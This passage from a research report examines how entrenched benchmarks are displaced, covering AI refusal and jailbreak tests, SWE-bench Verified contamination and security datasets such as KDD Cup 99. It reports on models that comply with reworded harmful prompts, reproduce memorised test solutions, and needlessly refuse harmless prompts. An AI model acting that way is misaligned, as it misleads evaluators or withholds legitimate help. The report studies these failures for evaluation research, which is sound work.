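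Lawsuits over harmful answers would not necessarily fill the gap. Timm and colleagues cite a news report on a Florida lawsuit that accuses OpenAI of letting ChatGPT help mass shooters, but such a case is about harm to victims. A dispute between a company and its AI vendor would be more relevant, especially if the company's records showed it chose the product because of a safety score.

Publishers of newer tests seem to think that buyers need better information. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index on 1 December 2026 to help decision-makers choose models. The index combines four public evaluations with a new test of whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) suggests that governments could require its minimum standard when they buy AI systems, but warns that meeting the standard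 does not certify a model as secure. However, these publishers are guessing at what buyers need, and they have an interest in people using their tests.

Two studies could answer most of this question. The first would measure real likelihood ratios, and it might need little new testing because AIMS has released HarmBench answers from 81 models and Gray Swan has attack results for 54. Researchers could take the models that appear in both, set a pass mark for HarmBench in advance, and count how many strong and weak models pass. If nearly all the weak ones passed, a vendor's claim to have passed would provide almost no evidence of security.

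The second study would measure buyers' beliefs. Researchers could ask purchasing managers how likely a product is to withstand a day of expert attack, then show them a score and ask again. A random half would also see how often weak products get the same score. If the likelihood ratio were 1.04, a manager who started at 50% should move to 51%. Managers who moved to 80% would be giving the score far too much weight. Comparing the two halves would show whether the extra information corrected the mistake. Researchers could also follow the managers through a real purchase to see whether their beliefs affected what they bought.

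## What has displaced entrenched benchmarks in machine learning

Entrenched benchmarks in machine learning have usually been displaced when someone who controlled a leaderboard, a software library or a major product launch stopped using them. Even then, the old test often stayed in use elsewhere. Creators who took a dataset offline had much less effect.

The best-known cases are not a fair sample, because people write about benchmarks that were replaced or caused a scandal, and rarely about those that a field keeps using. The cases therefore show what can displace a benchmark, but not how often it does.

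### GLUE and its successor

GLUE, released in April 2018, combines nine tests of how well a program understands English. Within about a year, the best model scored 88.4, above the estimated human score of 87.1. In May 2019, most of the same researchers released SuperGLUE. They kept two of GLUE's hardest tests, added six new ones and published scores for existing models. The best of these models trailed people by nearly 20 points.

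Large laboratories switched quickly from GLUE to SuperGLUE. Google reported T5's scores on both tests in October 2019, and OpenAI used SuperGLUE but not GLUE for GPT-3 in May 2020. But GLUE stayed common in research on training methods. In 2021, Microsoft researchers used GLUE to test LoRA, which adapts a model by training a small number of added parameters. They copied some of the competing methods' scores from earlier papers, which they couldn't have done with a new test.

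The successor didn't last long either. By January 2021, models had passed the human score on SuperGLUE too.

### Hosts that removed old tests

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, ran the Open LLM Leaderboard for models that anyone can download. TruthfulQA was one of its original tests. In June 2024, Hugging Face replaced all six tests then in use because they had become too easy for new models and some models showed signs of contamination. It also ran the major open models on the new tests, so users could compare them from the first day. In March 2025, it closed the leaderboard, which its maintainers thought was becoming obsolete.

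TruthfulQA lost its place on a prominent leaderboard overnight, but only on that leaderboard. Microsoft's catalogue still listed it 22 months later.

In December 2022, the maintainers of scikit-learn, a popular Python library for machine learning, removed the Boston housing dataset for ethical reasons. The data, from a 1978 study, describe 506 districts, and students have long used them to practise predicting house prices. One variable is calculated from the share of Black residents in each district. Scikit-learn had begun warning users about the dataset in September 2021, and it suggested housing data from California and from Ames, Iowa, as replacements.

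Anyone who still wanted the Boston data could get them with a few lines of code, which the library's error message included. Old tutorials also kept working with old versions of the library, so it's hard to say how fast use fell. But a beginner with a new version would no longer come across the dataset by default. The maintainers of AI testing tools could do the same with RealToxicityPrompts, adding a warning in one release and removing the dataset in a later one.

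### DukeMTMC after its withdrawal

DukeMTMC contains video of more than 2,000 people walking across Duke University's campus. Researchers used it to develop software that follows a person from one camera to another. The dataset's creators took it offline in 2019 after criticism over consent and surveillance. Microsoft withdrew MS-Celeb-1M, a large collection of face photographs, the same year.

Researchers kept using both datasets after they were withdrawn. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) analysed nearly 1,000 papers that cite these datasets or a third, Labeled Faces in the Wild, and found that some of this use was through derivatives, such as a version of DukeMTMC that other researchers had cropped and shared. Duke could remove its own copy, but it couldn't recall everyone else's or stop conferences from accepting papers based on them.

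A withdrawal of AdvBench would probably fail in the same way, because testing tools and later datasets already include its prompts.

### OpenAI's rejection of SWE-bench Verified

In SWE-bench, released in 2023, a model must write a fix for a real fault reported in open-source software. A program then runs hidden tests on the fix. In August 2024, OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that expert engineers had checked, and AI developers soon began routinely reporting their scores on it when they announced new models.

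In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and asked other developers to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the decision. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the slow improvement was due to the models or the test.

At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. Some tests rejected correct fixes because they required a detail the problem didn't mention, such as a particular function name. Others checked for features that nobody had asked the model to add.

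OpenAI also found that models had been trained on some of the problems and solutions. It had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. All three sometimes reproduced the original human fix or exact details of the problem. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only its identification number.

The audit found flaws in about 82 problems, so a model that failed all of those and solved everything else would score only 83.6%. Yet in June 2026, Anthropic reported 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5, according to R&D World (2026), which means the model passed at least about 60 of the flawed problems. The score doesn't show whether it remembered the solutions or had become good at guessing what the hidden tests required.

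### Whether the scores have vanished

SWE-bench Verified scores have become less prominent since OpenAI rejected the test. Anthropic still published them more than three months later in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but when R&D World compared those models with GPT-5.5, it had to leave the cell for OpenAI's score blank. In the text of its launch announcement, Anthropic instead cited FrontierCode, on which Fable 5 led. FrontierCode tests whether code meets the standards of a professional project.

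By September, two other developers had dropped SWE-bench Verified from their launches. The headings of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 include SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended, but not SWE-bench Verified. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), which announced a coding model, gave results on four benchmark versions, none from the SWE-bench family.

The research group Epoch AI still has a page for the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*. The page is now labeled "Flawed", but it also describes a major upgrade to the group's testing software in February 2026, less than two weeks before OpenAI's statement. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems contained errors, while OpenAI's audit implies a rate of at least 16%.

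OpenAI's decision may not have caused the decline. With scores above 95%, Anthropic had little room left to show progress and might have dropped the test anyway. OpenAI might also have abandoned the test because its competitors were winning. Later results on the recommended replacement, SWE-bench Pro, make that motive less likely, because GPT-5.5 did worse there too, scoring 58.6% against 69.2% for Claude Opus 4.8. They don't rule it out, since OpenAI couldn't have known in February how its competitors would do.

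### Why developers drop tests of ability

Leading developers often stop using tests of general ability without anyone campaigning against them. Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, collected the 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used in official results. Once a developer's models did very well on a benchmark, the developer tended to report it less often or stop altogether. On 27 of the benchmarks, at least one developer's models had reached 80%. Of the other 25, 23 dated from 2024 or 2025.

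This is better evidence than a handful of famous cases, because Deveci and Ataman started with the tests developers used, not with those that had been displaced. But they don't count how often developers dropped a test after a high score, or compare that with how often developers dropped one after a low score.

Developers with weaker models keep the old tests for longer. In *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, Agarwal and Jain (2026) found that the developers of four leading models did not report scores on MMLU or MATH-500, two older tests of knowledge and mathematics. The Indian company Sarvam AI still reported both for its largest model, which scored 90.6% on MMLU and 98.6% on MATH-500. On Humanity's Last Exam, a newer and harder test, the same model scored 11.2%, compared with 64.7% for Claude Opus 5.

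Sellers seem to be choosing tests they can pass, although Sarvam also published the 11.2%. A newer company may also report MMLU because readers know it, or to compare its model with older ones.

Old and new versions of a test can give very different impressions of the same model. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has models work through a computer's command line, Cognition reported 92.8% for SWE-2 and 89.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On Terminal-Bench 4, SWE-2 scored 27.3% and GPT-6 Astra 57.9%. Cognition published both sets of results, but a buyer who saw only the older scores would have thought SWE-2 was slightly better.

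Developers face less commercial pressure to replace safety benchmarks than capability benchmarks. A developer whose last model scored 95% on a coding test can't use that test to advertise a big improvement, but it can still advertise that a new model refused 99% of harmful requests, even if many earlier models did equally well.

### OpenAI's production benchmarks

OpenAI replaced an easy safety test of its own. The test, called the standard evaluation, had measured how well several generations of its models refused forbidden requests. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes it as "relatively saturated" and adds that it "no longer provides a useful signal of incremental changes". Shortly before GPT-5, OpenAI had introduced a harder set, called production benchmarks, with its ChatGPT agent product. The new set uses conversations that resemble real users' conversations with its models, often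 with many turns.

For GPT-5, OpenAI published both sets and ran older models on the new one for comparison. On the new set, GPT-5's fast version did significantly worse than GPT-4o on threatening hate speech and exploitative sexual content, but significantly better on requests for help with crime. OpenAI's reviewers judged the sexual content failures to be of low severity. OpenAI would have had little reason to publish this test if it wanted only flattering results.

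OpenAI also planned to stop publishing the standard set soon. Eight months later, in its system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave results from the production benchmarks and referred to the standard set as an earlier one. It again said it had made the change because the older tests had become relatively saturated.

OpenAI didn't immediately replace every test on which its models scored nearly perfectly. The GPT-5 card also included a jailbreak test named after StrongREJECT, on which GPT-5's slower "thinking" version gave acceptable answers 99.5% to 99.9% of the time. Despite the name, OpenAI built the test by adding known jailbreaks to requests from its own refusal set, rather than to StrongREJECT's prompts.

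### Anthropic's harder prompts

Anthropic added new safety tests but kept its existing ones. By August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 was giving harmless answers to 98.76% of single harmful requests, according to Anthropic, up from 97.27% for Opus 4. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic called these tests "nearly saturated" but "still helpful for identifying clear regressions". It also expanded them, adding prompts in Hindi and a category on powerful explosives.

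The company also tried to build a harder version. It generated 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless prompts in each of 14 areas, for a total of 140,000, compared with about 6,000 handwritten prompts in the original set. It then reworded the harmful ones to make their purpose less explicit, much as Golchin and Wetter did with AdvBench.

The rewording barely affected the results. The original set covers seven languages and the new one only English, so the fairest comparison uses the English results from both. The table gives the share of harmful requests that received a harmless answer.

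| Model | Original prompts, English | Harder prompts, English |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.11% | 99.18% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99.48% | 99.28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.60% | 98.40% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99.00% | 98.62% |

Opus 4.6 did slightly better on the supposedly harder prompts. Those prompts didn't include the new explosives category, which may have made them easier, but the test was clearly close to saturated from the start.

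Golchin and Wetter's rewording, by contrast, got most of the ten models they tested to comply with most requests. Anthropic's newer models may be better at recognising a hidden purpose, or Anthropic's reworded prompts may have kept more signs of harm. The two teams also used different judges. Running both sets of reworded prompts on the same models with the same judge would show how much each of these differences matters.

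The harder harmless prompts were more useful because they showed a large difference in needless refusals between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which the old test had hidden. Anthropic made these prompts by wrapping ordinary questions in long justifications. Sonnet 4.5 refused 8.50% of them, compared with 0.04% of the original harmless prompts in English. Opus 4.6 refused 0.04% of the new prompts.

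Other saturated tests remain. The September 2026 card still has a section on BBQ, the older public test of stereotypes. It also describes a test of whether a model can run a deceptive influence campaign. Anthropic says this test appears saturated and, partly for that reason, treats the result as inconclusive. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, complained that Anthropic's tests of how independently a model can work were "fully saturated" and saw "no signs of fixing this".

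### Which methods worked

| Old test | Who acted | What they did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | Most of its own creators | Released a harder successor in 2019 | Leading laboratories switched within about a year, but research on training methods kept using GLUE |
| TruthfulQA | Hugging Face | Replaced it and five other tests in June 2024 | It left the leaderboard at once but stayed in other catalogues |
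| Boston housing | Scikit-learn's maintainers | Warned users in 2021 and removed it in 2022 | It left new versions of the library but remained easy to download |
| DukeMTMC | Its creators | Took it offline in 2019 | Researchers kept using copies and derivatives |
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI, which created it | Stopped reporting it in February 2026 | Anthropic reported it in June but gave it no heading in September |
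| OpenAI's standard refusal test | OpenAI | Added a harder test in 2025 | OpenAI was calling it an earlier test by April 2026 |

Entrenched benchmarks were displaced fastest when a host removed them, because one decision changed what every visitor or user saw. Leading laboratories also switched quickly when a benchmark's original team released a successor. OpenAI's refusal to report SWE-bench Verified took longer to show any effect because competitors could ignore it. Taking DukeMTMC offline was least effective because its creators didn't control the copies or the journals and conferences that published results.

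### How the three explanations did

The lock-in explanation predicted that a new test would spread faster if its publisher also provided older models' scores on it. SuperGLUE, Hugging Face and OpenAI all provided such scores, which fits the prediction. But publishers normally run existing models when they launch a test, so the scores may not be why these tests succeeded. GLUE's long use in research on training methods is better evidence for lock-in, because those researchers depended on scores from earlier papers.

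Lock-in poorly explains which benchmarks leading developers report in their announcements. Deveci and Ataman noticed that companies often report different benchmarks from one another, and that the same company changes its selection between models. If comparability mattered most to these companies, they would have kept more benchmarks in common.

These cases hardly test the filing explanation, because buyers and auditors didn't ask companies for results on GLUE or the Boston house prices dataset. DukeMTMC fits one part of it, since its creators could declare the data unsuitable, but only journals and conferences could refuse results based on it.

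The incentive explanation predicted that sellers with strong models would adopt harder tests first and those with weak models would keep the old scores longest. Anthropic's use of FrontierCode, on which its model came first, and Sarvam's use of MMLU both fit this prediction. OpenAI's production benchmarks fit less well because they showed a new model doing worse than an old one in some categories. But these benchmarks were private, so competitors couldn't use them to embarrass OpenAI.

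Hugging Face replaced old benchmarks in a single release in 2024, and Microsoft and Stanford could do the same with an old safety test. Stanford, for example, could keep SimpleSafetyTests as a minimum standard but stop counting it in the average score.

A fairer study of displacement would start with a list of benchmarks made before anyone knew which would last. Akhtar and colleagues identified 190 benchmarks in 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. Researchers could record when each developer stopped reporting each benchmark, the last score it reported, and whether a successor, a critical audit or a competitor's withdrawal came shortly before. Including the benchmarks that nobody dropped would show how often each of these events fails to displace a benchmark.

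## What has displaced entrenched tests and standards in software security

In software security, several tests and standards stayed in use for ten years or more after researchers exposed serious weaknesses in them. They disappeared mainly where someone, such as a browser maker or a government agency, could refuse to accept them. The longest-running case is a dataset for detecting network attacks. The first detailed critique of its underlying data appeared in 2000, and researchers were still testing new methods on a version of it in October 2026.

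### Simulated traffic from 1998

An intrusion detection system watches a network for signs of attack. In 1998, the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored a comparison of such systems by MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems*, by Lippmann, Fried and colleagues, describes the test bed the laboratory built to generate its own traffic. The laboratory simulated a medium-sized US Air Force base and added attacks by hand, because real traffic contains private emails and passwords, and nobody can be certain which real connections are hostile.

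A year later, the organisers of the KDD Cup, a data-mining contest, turned these recordings into a table. Each of its roughly 4.9 million training rows describes one connection with 41 features, such as its duration and the number of failed logins. A label marks the connection as normal or names the attack. Researchers could then work on intrusion detection without handling raw network traffic, and KDD Cup 99 became the field's usual test.

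### McHugh's critique

McHugh's *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (November 2000) is a long critique of the DARPA evaluation. The laboratory that ran the evaluation had claimed that its simulated traffic resembled several months of samples from Air Force bases, but it had published almost nothing to support this. Nobody outside the laboratory could tell whether a system that raised few false alarms on the simulated traffic would do the same on a real network.

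McHugh also expected the data to have a lasting influence, because it was the only large collection that allowed repeatable comparisons. McHugh quotes a warning from Stephen Moshier, an early researcher in software that picks out words in speech. Moshier had compared techniques on a shared collection of recordings and found that the results changed with a different collection. The results stabilized only when the collection became much larger.

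### A detector that should not have worked

Three years later, Mahoney and Chan (2003), in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*, showed how unrealistic the traffic was. Using the laboratory's second set of recordings, from 1999, they built a detector so crude that it "could not possibly work". It examined a single byte of each packet that opened a connection. It recorded which of the 256 possible values appeared in attack-free training traffic, then raised an alarm at any other value.

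The best version of the detector read one byte of the sender's address and found 79 of 177 attacks, or 45%. The top four systems in the official 1999 evaluation had found between 40% and 55% of the attacks they were designed to detect. Mahoney and Chan then mixed in real traffic from a university server and ran the detector again.

| Byte examined | Attacks found (false alarms), simulated traffic | Attacks found (false alarms), mixed with real traffic |
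|---|---|---|
| Sender's address, third byte | 79 (43) | 0 (0) |
| Time to live | 24 (4) | 5 (43) |
| Window size, high byte | 15 (2) | 7 (112) |

The sender's address helped detect attacks in the simulation because so few outside addresses appeared in its normal traffic. Only 29 opened connections during the attack-free weeks, compared with 24,924 in the real traffic. An unfamiliar address was therefore suspicious in the simulation, but a real web server gets new visitors all the time.

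"Time to live" is a counter that stops lost packets from circulating forever. In many attacks, its value was one lower than in normal traffic, probably because the laboratory had generated the attacks and the normal traffic on different machines. A detector that had learnt only this difference could appear to recognise attacks.

Mahoney and Chan showed that the test was flawed, but they thought the simulated data were still usable if researchers mixed in real traffic. They had no good alternative, since public collections of real traffic had the contents removed for privacy.

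### Brugger's appeal to another field

By 2007, security researchers had largely lost faith in the DARPA data, but data-mining researchers still trusted it. Brugger warned them in a letter to a data-mining newsletter, *KDD Cup '99 dataset (Network Intrusion) considered harmful* (2007). Many security researchers had told Brugger that they would reject any paper based solely on the DARPA data. When Brugger submitted a study that used it, one reviewer replied that the work might have had some value five years earlier.

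Brugger asked researchers to stop using KDD Cup 99, the websites that hosted it to carry a warning, and reviewers to mark down or reject papers that relied on it alone. The last request would have extended the security field's practice to data mining.

One of Brugger's main arguments against KDD Cup 99 was weaker than it looked, because the dataset's 41 features don't include the time to live. Brugger had cited the time-to-live quirk as proof that the DARPA data, and by extension KDD Cup 99, were "fundamentally broken". In 2009, Tavallaee, Bagheri and colleagues concluded in *A Detailed Analysis of the KDD CUP 99 Data Set* that none of the quirks Mahoney and Chan had found affected the 41 features. McHugh's objection still applied, because nobody had shown that the original traffic was realistic.

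Researchers kept using the dataset after the appeal. *A review of KDD99 dataset usage in intrusion detection and machine learning* (Özgür et al., 2016) examined 149 articles published in 65 journals between 2010 and 2015, about 25 a year. It estimated that counting conference papers and other journals would triple the total, and called KDD Cup 99 the field's "de facto" dataset.

### The repair that kept the data in use

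Tavallaee and colleagues found different faults in KDD Cup 99. About 78% of the training records and 75% of the test records were duplicates. Attacks made up 250,436 of the 311,027 test records, so a program that called every connection an attack would have been right 81% of the time.

The test was also very easy. The team trained seven common machine-learning methods three times each, and all 21 resulting classifiers correctly labelled 98% of the training records and about 87% of the test records. Many papers took their test items from the training records, so they could report about 98% accuracy even with a simple method.

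Duplicates could also distort comparisons between methods. A support vector machine scored only 65% on the original test, partly because it misclassified a record that appeared many times. It was the only one of the seven methods that did better after the team removed the duplicates.

The team's repaired version, NSL-KDD, contains no duplicates and fewer easy records. To choose the records, the team grouped them by how many of the 21 classifiers had labelled them correctly, then took a smaller share of the larger groups. All 21 classifiers had correctly labelled 10,694 of the new test set's 22,544 records, or 47%, compared with 83% before this sampling.

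NSL-KDD improved the test of classifiers without providing better evidence about real networks. Tavallaee and colleagues acknowledged that some of the problems McHugh had identified remained, and justified the dataset by the lack of public alternatives. Researchers could also answer critics by saying they were using the corrected version. Removing AdvBench's near-duplicate prompts without changing the blunt wording of the rest could have a similar effect.

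### Why recent reviews disagree

Goldschmidt and Chudá (2025), in *Network Intrusion Datasets*, checked the datasets used in 45 papers on network intrusion detection from leading security conferences between 2020 and 2023. Only one paper used KDD Cup 99, and three used NSL-KDD.

By contrast, *Temporal Analysis Framework for Intrusion Detection Systems* (Parlanti and Catania, 2025) reviewed 44 studies published between 2020 and October 2025 and found NSL-KDD among the three most used datasets.

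The reviews cover similar periods, so a recent decline can't explain the difference. It most likely comes from where the studies were published. Goldschmidt and Chudá chose conferences in the top two tiers of a computing ranking, where they expected reviewers to be stricter. Parlanti and Catania accepted journals and proceedings from the upper half of a much broader ranking. The result fits Brugger's account of two fields with different rules.

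But the reviews also differ in subject. Parlanti and Catania looked for methods that account for time and excluded studies devoted to areas such as vehicles, medical monitoring and industrial control. Researchers in those areas often need specialised data, so excluding their studies probably increased the share of general datasets such as NSL-KDD.

A third review shows how a selection rule can hide the use of old datasets. Roszeitis, Jüttner and Buchmann (2026), in *Few-Shot Learning for Network Intrusion Detection*, found NSL-KDD in only one of 21 studies of systems that learn from very few examples. But they had excluded studies in which at least half the datasets dated from before 2007, and removed four papers for this reason.

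Most of the 45 conference papers used data collected for the study, so security researchers did not all move to one better public test. Collecting their own data made these researchers' tests more relevant to the attacks they were studying, but most did not share the data, so others often could not repeat the tests.

### Reasons researchers give for using it

Recent papers explain why they still use the old data. *Jev-IDS* (October 2026), perhaps the clearest, acknowledges that NSL-KDD doesn't reflect current traffic but uses it because it allows "direct comparison with a broad body of prior work". *BARS* (July 2026) moved its NSL-KDD results to an appendix, where it kept them for comparison with earlier studies but didn't use them to judge which method was best.

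Both papers are direct evidence for lock-in, although *BARS* also shows how a researcher can keep the comparison without relying on it.

Researchers use old datasets for convenience as well as comparison. *IntrusionX* (2025) prefers NSL-KDD partly because it is compact and easy to obtain, while newer datasets are large and difficult to prepare. Some researchers also seem less troubled by the criticism. *Hyperparameter Tuning-Based Optimized Performance Analysis of Machine Learning Algorithms* (December 2025) mentions the duplicates in KDD Cup 99 but still calls it "a widely accepted benchmark".

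KDD Cup 99 and NSL-KDD remain in use despite a warning about the first and the loss of the official download for the second. Fraunhofer FKIE, a German research institute, advises in its catalogue that KDD Cup 99 be used "with reservations, if at all". UNB, the Canadian university where Tavallaee's team made NSL-KDD, no longer offers the dataset on its page, but Fraunhofer FKIE says an unofficial copy is available on GitHub.

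### A successor with its own errors

The most popular replacement is CIC-IDS2017, from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity at the same university. The institute's *Intrusion detection evaluation dataset (CIC-IDS2017)* page justifies the new data by noting that most of 11 earlier datasets were out of date and unreliable. Goldschmidt and Chudá found CIC-IDS2017 in 29% of the 45 papers they examined, more than any other public dataset. It also appeared in 11 of the 21 studies that Roszeitis and colleagues reviewed.

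*Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset* (Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen, 2021) reported serious errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset. One came from the program that divided the traffic into connections. A normal internet connection closes only after both sides have signalled that they are finished, but the program stopped recording after the first signal. It then treated the few leftover packets as a new connection and gave them the same label as the original. These fragments made up 25.9% of the dataset and about half of the data for several kinds of attack.

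The labels were also unreliable. The creators marked traffic as an attack if it passed between certain machines at certain times, whether or not anything harmful happened. As a result, the attacker sent no data in many of the connections labeled as attacks. Another attack was meant to exhaust a web server by holding connections open, but the tool used to run it sent requests to close them.

Engelen and colleagues rebuilt or relabelled more than a fifth of the records and released the result. *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets* (Liu, Engelen and colleagues, 2022) then examined errors in both CIC-IDS2017 and its 2018 successor. *Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset and the significant differences in detection performances* reported further faults in the labels and recorded traffic.

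Even so, most of the leading-conference papers that used CIC-IDS2017 relied on the original version, with its known errors. Goldschmidt and Chudá think this suggests that researchers didn't know about the errors or the corrections. Some of the papers were probably finished before the corrections came out, since the review covers papers from 2020 onward.

Engelen and colleagues got the highest scores yet reported on the data after correcting it, so other researchers might have improved their results by switching. A wish for flattering results therefore doesn't explain well why they stayed with the original. The ability to compare results with earlier studies also gives them little reason to stay. Six studies in the review by Roszeitis and colleagues gave an F1-score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, for CIC-IDS2017. The scores ranged from 0.673 to 0.995, but they are hard to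 compare because the researchers set up their tests differently.

A simpler explanation is that people download the version they find first. Some researchers do look further. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (November 2026) used the corrected data and also removed duplicates and records with conflicting labels. The Canadian institute could reach many more people by putting the corrected files, or a prominent link to them, on its download page.

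### The WildList and the VB100 award

The antivirus industry had an entrenched test whose award appeared on product packaging. From 1993, the WildList recorded viruses that at least two of its volunteer experts had found on real users' computers. In 1998, the magazine Virus Bulletin began giving its VB100 award to products that detected every virus on the list and raised no false alarms on a set of clean files.

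Many of the experts worked for antivirus companies, so the companies often had samples of the viruses before the test. Failing was therefore embarrassing, but passing showed only that a product could recognise threats the industry already knew. SimpleSafetyTests has the same strengths and weaknesses as a test of leading AI models.

The list became less representative as criminals changed their methods. It covered programs that copy themselves, while attackers increasingly used Trojans, which pose as harmless software and don't spread by themselves. At Virus Bulletin's own conference in 2007, the testers Andreas Marx and Frank Dessmann presented a critique called *The WildList is Dead, Long Live the WildList!*

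Virus Bulletin kept its award but updated the test behind it. By the end of the 2010s, it was also using a more current list from the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization, an industry body founded in 2008. Companies could keep displaying a familiar logo while taking a more up-to-date test. Virus Bulletin could do this because it owned the name and ran the tests itself. Nobody has that control over AdvBench, which anyone can run and describe as they like.

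### SHA-1 and the browser makers

SHA-1, which the US standards agency NIST published in 1995, turns any file into a 160-bit fingerprint. Websites relied on these fingerprints in their certificates, the digital documents that prove a site's identity to a browser. If an attacker could make a harmless certificate and a fake one with the same fingerprint, a signature on the first would also be valid for the second.

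Finding two files with the same SHA-1 hash by brute force should take about 2⁸⁰ attempts. In 2005, Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu described a method that needed about 2⁶⁹, roughly 2,000 times fewer. This was still too expensive for most attackers, and websites kept using SHA-1 for years.

Browser makers eventually set deadlines for dropping SHA-1. Microsoft announced in November 2013 that Windows would stop trusting SHA-1 website certificates in 2017, and Google announced in September 2014 that Chrome would begin showing warnings. Rules agreed by browser makers and certificate sellers required the sellers to stop issuing SHA-1 certificates at the start of 2016. Chrome stopped accepting them from public issuers in January 2017.

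Chrome had already acted against SHA-1 when researchers from Google and the Dutch institute CWI published the first pair of files with the same SHA-1 fingerprint on 23 February 2017. Mozilla finished a planned phase-out in Firefox the next day. People often credit the demonstration with ending SHA-1, but the 2005 result had given browser makers a reason to act, and their deadlines forced websites to change.

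The deadlines applied only to websites. Git, a program that developers use to track changes to code, also relied on SHA-1. In 2017, it adopted a version of the function that detects known attacks, but kept the same fingerprints so that existing projects would still work. NIST announced in 2022 that federal agencies should stop using SHA-1 completely by the end of 2030, 25 years after Wang's team described their attack.

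### Forced password changes

For decades, many organisations made employees change their passwords every few months so that a stolen password would soon stop working. In 2010, Yinqian Zhang, Fabian Monrose and Michael Reiter tested this on more than 7,700 old accounts at the University of North Carolina. Users tended to make small, predictable changes, so someone who knew an old password could guess the next one within five attempts for 17% of accounts. With a stolen file of scrambled passwords to check guesses against, a computer could work out 41% of the new passwords in about three seconds each.

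In June 2017, NIST advised organisations that they "should not" require regular password changes unless there was evidence that someone had stolen a password. The 2025 edition of its guidelines strengthened this to "shall not". The guidelines bind only federal agencies, but many companies follow them. Microsoft removed regular password changes from its recommended Windows settings in 2019.

Companies that handle card payments still have a reason to make users change their passwords regularly. Version 4.0 of the card industry's security standard, published in 2022, requires a change every 90 days where a password is the only way to log in. Companies can instead continuously analyse the security of each account, but a fixed schedule is easier to show to an auditor. A company could therefore follow NIST's advice on one system and the old rule on another.

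This case supports the filing explanation, because the research was the same for everyone but organisations changed at different times depending on whose rules they had to follow.

### FIPS 140-2

A standard can end without a dramatic failure, as FIPS 140-2 did. NIST published it in May 2001 to set requirements for the parts of a product that encrypt data. American federal agencies generally have to buy certified products, so the standard mattered a great deal commercially.

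A certificate covers one version of a product. If the vendor changes the encryption code to fix a flaw, the new version may need another assessment, and a customer may have to choose between the certified version and the safer one. An AI developer would face a similar problem if a regulator certified one version of a model and the developer then had to change it quickly to block a new jailbreak.

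NIST asked for comments on a replacement for FIPS 140-2 in January 2005 and published drafts in 2007 and 2009, but it didn't approve FIPS 140-3 until March 2019. Laboratories could test products against the new standard from September 2020, and a year later NIST began closing the old scheme to new applicants. It set 21 September 2026 as the date for moving all remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates to a historical list. Agencies could keep products on that list in existing systems but were not supposed to choose them for new ones.

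Replacing FIPS 140-2 took 21 years from the first request for comments, including 14 before NIST approved a successor. A single authority can be as slow as thousands of independent researchers. But once NIST set a date, vendors knew their old certificates would lose their value whether or not their competitors moved first.

### Whether proof was ever enough

| Test or standard | First serious critique or review | When its main use ended | Years | Who forced the change |
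|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA data and KDD Cup 99, leading security conferences | 2000 | Many reviewers opposed it by 2007; rare by 2020–2023 | 7 to 20 | Probably reviewers |
| KDD Cup 99 and NSL-KDD, other research | 2000 | Still in use | 26 so far | Nobody |
| CIC-IDS2017, uncorrected version | 2021 | No clear end | 5 so far | Nobody |
| WildList as the sole source of VB100's virus samples | 2007 | By the end of the 2010s | About 12 at most | Virus Bulletin |
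| SHA-1 in website certificates | 2005 | 2017 | 12 | Browser makers |
| Forced password changes, NIST guidelines | 2010 | 2017 | 7 | NIST |
| Forced password changes, card payments | 2010 | Still an accepted method | 16 so far | Nobody |
| FIPS 140-2 | 2005 | 2026, the date set by NIST | 21 | NIST |

The years are approximate because people can disagree about which critique was the first serious one. For passwords, the table starts with the North Carolina study, although some experts objected earlier. Like the machine-learning cases, these well-known examples probably make change look more common than it is.

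In these cases, published proof of a flaw never ended a test's use everywhere unless someone had the power to reject that use. The nearest exception is KDD Cup 99 at the leading security conferences. Researchers there may have stopped using it because the criticism convinced them rather than because they feared rejection. Rejected submissions could help settle this. If conferences still received many papers based only on NSL-KDD and turned them down, reviewers were mainly responsible for its disappearance. If hardly anyone submitted such papers, the criticism had probably changed researchers' own standards, perhaps with help from earlier rejections.

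Proof of a flaw still mattered because it gave browser makers and NIST grounds to act. But it had an effect only where someone used it to change a rule. Security reviewers could reject papers at their own conferences but not at data-mining journals, and browser makers had no authority over Git.

Use of the early AI safety datasets could split in the same way. Specialists in jailbreaks may stop accepting AdvBench's plain prompts as a test of refusals, while researchers in neighbouring fields continue to use them. For example, someone who develops a way to make models smaller or faster may want a quick check that the model still refuses harmful requests, and may not follow debates about safety testing. Brugger's third request would be a practical remedy. Reviewers in those fields could accept an AdvBench score as a comparison with earlier work but reject a safety claim that rests on it alone.

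## Do tests with built-in replacement avoid the problem?

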